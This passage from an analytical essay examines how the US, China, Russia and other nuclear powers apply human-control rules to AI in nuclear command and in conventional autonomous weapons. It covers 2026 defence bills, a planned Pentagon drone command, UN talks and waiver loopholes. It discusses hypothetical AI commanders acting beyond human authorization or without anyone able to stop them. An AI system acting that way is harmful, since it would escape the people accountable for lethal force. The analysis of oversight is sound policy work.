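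The House of Representatives passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Its armed services committee's draft had left more to the Pentagon. The department would have a year to update its policy, and would need procedures to identify the human commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping each use of force. The committee went further in one respect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, because its members wanted the limits to cover mission planning and target selection, which are the jobs an AI commander would do.

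A separate bipartisan House proposal would come closer to a nuclear-style rule. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would subject every intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The word "or" weakens this considerably, because oversight alone would be enough, and that could mean an officer watching a screen. For the first five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is a sensible guard against two AI systems making the same mistake, but it would not have protected the school in Minab, where the source without AI was the outdated database. The proposal would exempt missile defence.

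None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. A Senate vote to open debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour, 46 against and 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's draft spending bill from November, still refers to the defence act by its Senate bill number. Congress often finishes the act in the last weeks of the year, and the two chambers would first have to agree on one text, so the final act could include the nuclear ban but narrow the conventional rules, or do the reverse.

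### A command for drones

The Pentagon is building an organization for autonomous weapons faster than Congress is writing rules for them. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets target dates of 7 January for giving the president the name of the first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

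Congress must authorize a new combatant command. The memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress did not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate's defence bill would create a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, so the two branches mostly agree on the idea.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons quickly, which includes "winning the cost exchange." The mission statement Vincent quotes contains nothing about preventing unauthorized use, and the plan includes nothing like the civilian custody of the early atomic bombs. A drone command could still help negative control, because one headquarters could insist on a single standard for signed permits, but shared software would also make it more likely that one fault would affect many weapons.

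Under the Senate committee's plan, the new combatant command would train and equip the forces, and other combatant commands would use the drones in battle. The people who best understood the software would therefore not set its limits in a war. Nuclear crews have worked under a similar division, but their orders require far less interpretation.

### China and Russia

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the United States and China had publicly agreed on this. Their statement covered only that decision, not warning systems, targeting or conventional weapons.

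China's November 2025 white paper on arms control goes much further, calling for people to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". No other major power has come so close to extending the norm against unauthorized use from nuclear weapons to military AI in general. The white paper also gives the right reason for human control, whereas most Western texts tend to cite judgement, responsibility or the law.

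How much this commits China to depends on the word "relevant". In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that were lethal, worked without any human control throughout a mission, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all these criteria. An AI commander with an off switch would not meet them, even if nobody supervised it. The white paper may also reflect the Communist Party's concern with controlling its own army, in which case Beijing could be sincere and still see no problem with an AI that obeys the Party.

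Russia told the UN in December 2024 that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint", and that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. It was firmer on nuclear weapons, saying in its report for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

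Keeping a human in the loop still leaves room for a lot of automation. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. Its designers considered making it fully automatic, but the version they built left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. Few people have found that very reassuring. The officers would have had to decide based on automated reports of explosions and broken communications.

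### The other nuclear powers

Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar promises about nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Their policy papers and conduct at the UN show far more varied positions on autonomy in conventional weapons.

| State | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop "in all cases" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; no weapon banned |
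| China | Human control over the decision to use them | Human control of "all relevant" systems; narrow idea of what to ban |
| Russia | Human judgement has a "decisive role" | Human control, by means each state chooses; opposes binding rules |
| Britain | Human political control "at all times" | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
| France | Human control of all critical actions | Rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, accepts partly autonomous ones |
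| India | Decisions stay "under human control" | Considers a treaty premature |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges others to | Has long called for a treaty banning them |

France is the clearest example of a categorical rule for conventional weapons. In 2021 its defence ethics committee advised the government to give up weapons that can change their own rules of engagement beyond a set framework without the command assessing the situation. The committee accepted weapons that make some decisions within limits set by people. An AI commander that stayed within a signed permit might well fall into the accepted category.

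India and Pakistan take similar positions on nuclear weapons but nearly opposite ones on conventional weapons. India has the larger army and technology industry and would probably gain more from autonomous weapons, while Pakistan would have more to fear from them. Their conventional positions seem to follow from military advantage, since a general attitude to machines making decisions would not explain why they diverge.

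### Two international texts

In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The first version included a clause saying that governments should keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons. That clause was reportedly dropped by November, when other governments joined. The declaration kept its broader commitments, such as being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it.

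Here the nuclear rule disappeared and the general one survived, which is the opposite of what the American bills would lead one to expect. This is weak evidence, because the United States has since renewed its own nuclear promise and most of the countries that signed had no nuclear weapons. But it suggests that a government can announce the nuclear rule more easily than it can negotiate one with other countries.

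On 21 November 2026 governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference left open whether it would be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Because the forum works by consensus, either country could block a text.

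Even so, negotiations on autonomous conventional weapons now have a deadline, although the rule for those weapons is looser than the one for AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions of what a human in the loop requires for nuclear weapons, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle.

### How little binds anyone

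A president could drop the nuclear promise by publishing a new policy. Section 1638 is law, but it only states policy, and its wording, "should not compromise," is weak. The Biden–Xi statement was not a treaty, and neither government could check the other's compliance, because that would require inspecting software in the other's most secret facilities.

The rules for conventional weapons are no firmer. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive the reviews. Congress has so far mostly required reports. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the defence act for 2026, it must also tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the directive, with an unclassified explanation and an estimate of how long the waiver will last. It does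 not have to tell them if the waiver lasts longer than estimated.

The same act orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems against a common standard by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. An AI commander with five thousand weapons might have only a few dozen users, so the assessment could miss it.

Waiver notices have some value because they give senators a reason to ask questions. The locks on nuclear weapons in Europe began with members of Congress asking questions at an air base. But the notices go to committees, which can do little quickly if they object.

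### A weaker rule or a different one

One reading is that the nuclear norm does not carry over to conventional weapons. The senators who drafted the 2027 bill considered both kinds of weapon and wrote a prohibition for nuclear weapons and encouragement for conventional ones, so they can hardly have overlooked the comparison. The exceptions, the waivers and the January memo also support this reading.

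On the other reading, the conventional rules are a weaker form of the nuclear ones. The directive already covers tampering, intruders, limits of time and place, and what a weapon should do when it can't stay within those limits. The Senate bill would add records and manual control. China's white paper explicitly mentions unauthorized actions. These texts share the aim of nuclear control but don't sacrifice military performance to achieve it, as nuclear control does.

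Promising to keep the nuclear decision in human hands requires almost no sacrifice, because no president wants to give that decision to a machine and it would come up once, if ever. Requiring human approval for conventional attacks would mean giving something up every day of a war. A government could therefore care equally about unauthorized use in both cases and still write a strict rule for nuclear weapons and a loose one for drones. This makes the difference between the rules weaker evidence than it seems that nuclear controls would not carry over to conventional forces. For the same reason, the strict nuclear wording is weak evidence of how much governments would sacrifice to keep it, and the coded locks of the 1960s were a much better test.

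Politicians also give different reasons for the nuclear and conventional rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, in its summary of her *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), justifies the nuclear ban by the weapons' potential for mass destruction. It justifies the rule against autonomous killing without human involvement by the need for somebody to be accountable for each use of lethal force. Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible officer but a poor reason to fit a lock, because an officer can be fully responsible for an AI commander that he cannot stop. Slotkin's office would have people set the limits within which the machines use force, and an AI commander with a written mission could satisfy that requirement.

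At present, both rules depend mostly on whether a weapon is nuclear. If preventing harm were the reason for both, they would depend on how much harm an attack could cause. Suppose an AI commander sends conventional drones against a radar that turns out to be part of an enemy's nuclear warning system. No promise about nuclear weapons applies, because nobody has used one, although few conventional attacks could be more dangerous. The directive ties testing and protection to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the Coons–Reed bill has two levels of risk. But neither requires higher-level approval for software that directs five thousand weapons than for a single drone.

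On balance, the second reading fits the texts better, as long as "weaker" means weak enough to allow an AI commander. The rewritten directive would be a good test. If it treated command software as a weapon and required stricter approval the more weapons the software controlled, the Pentagon would be applying the reasoning behind nuclear control to conventional forces for the first time.
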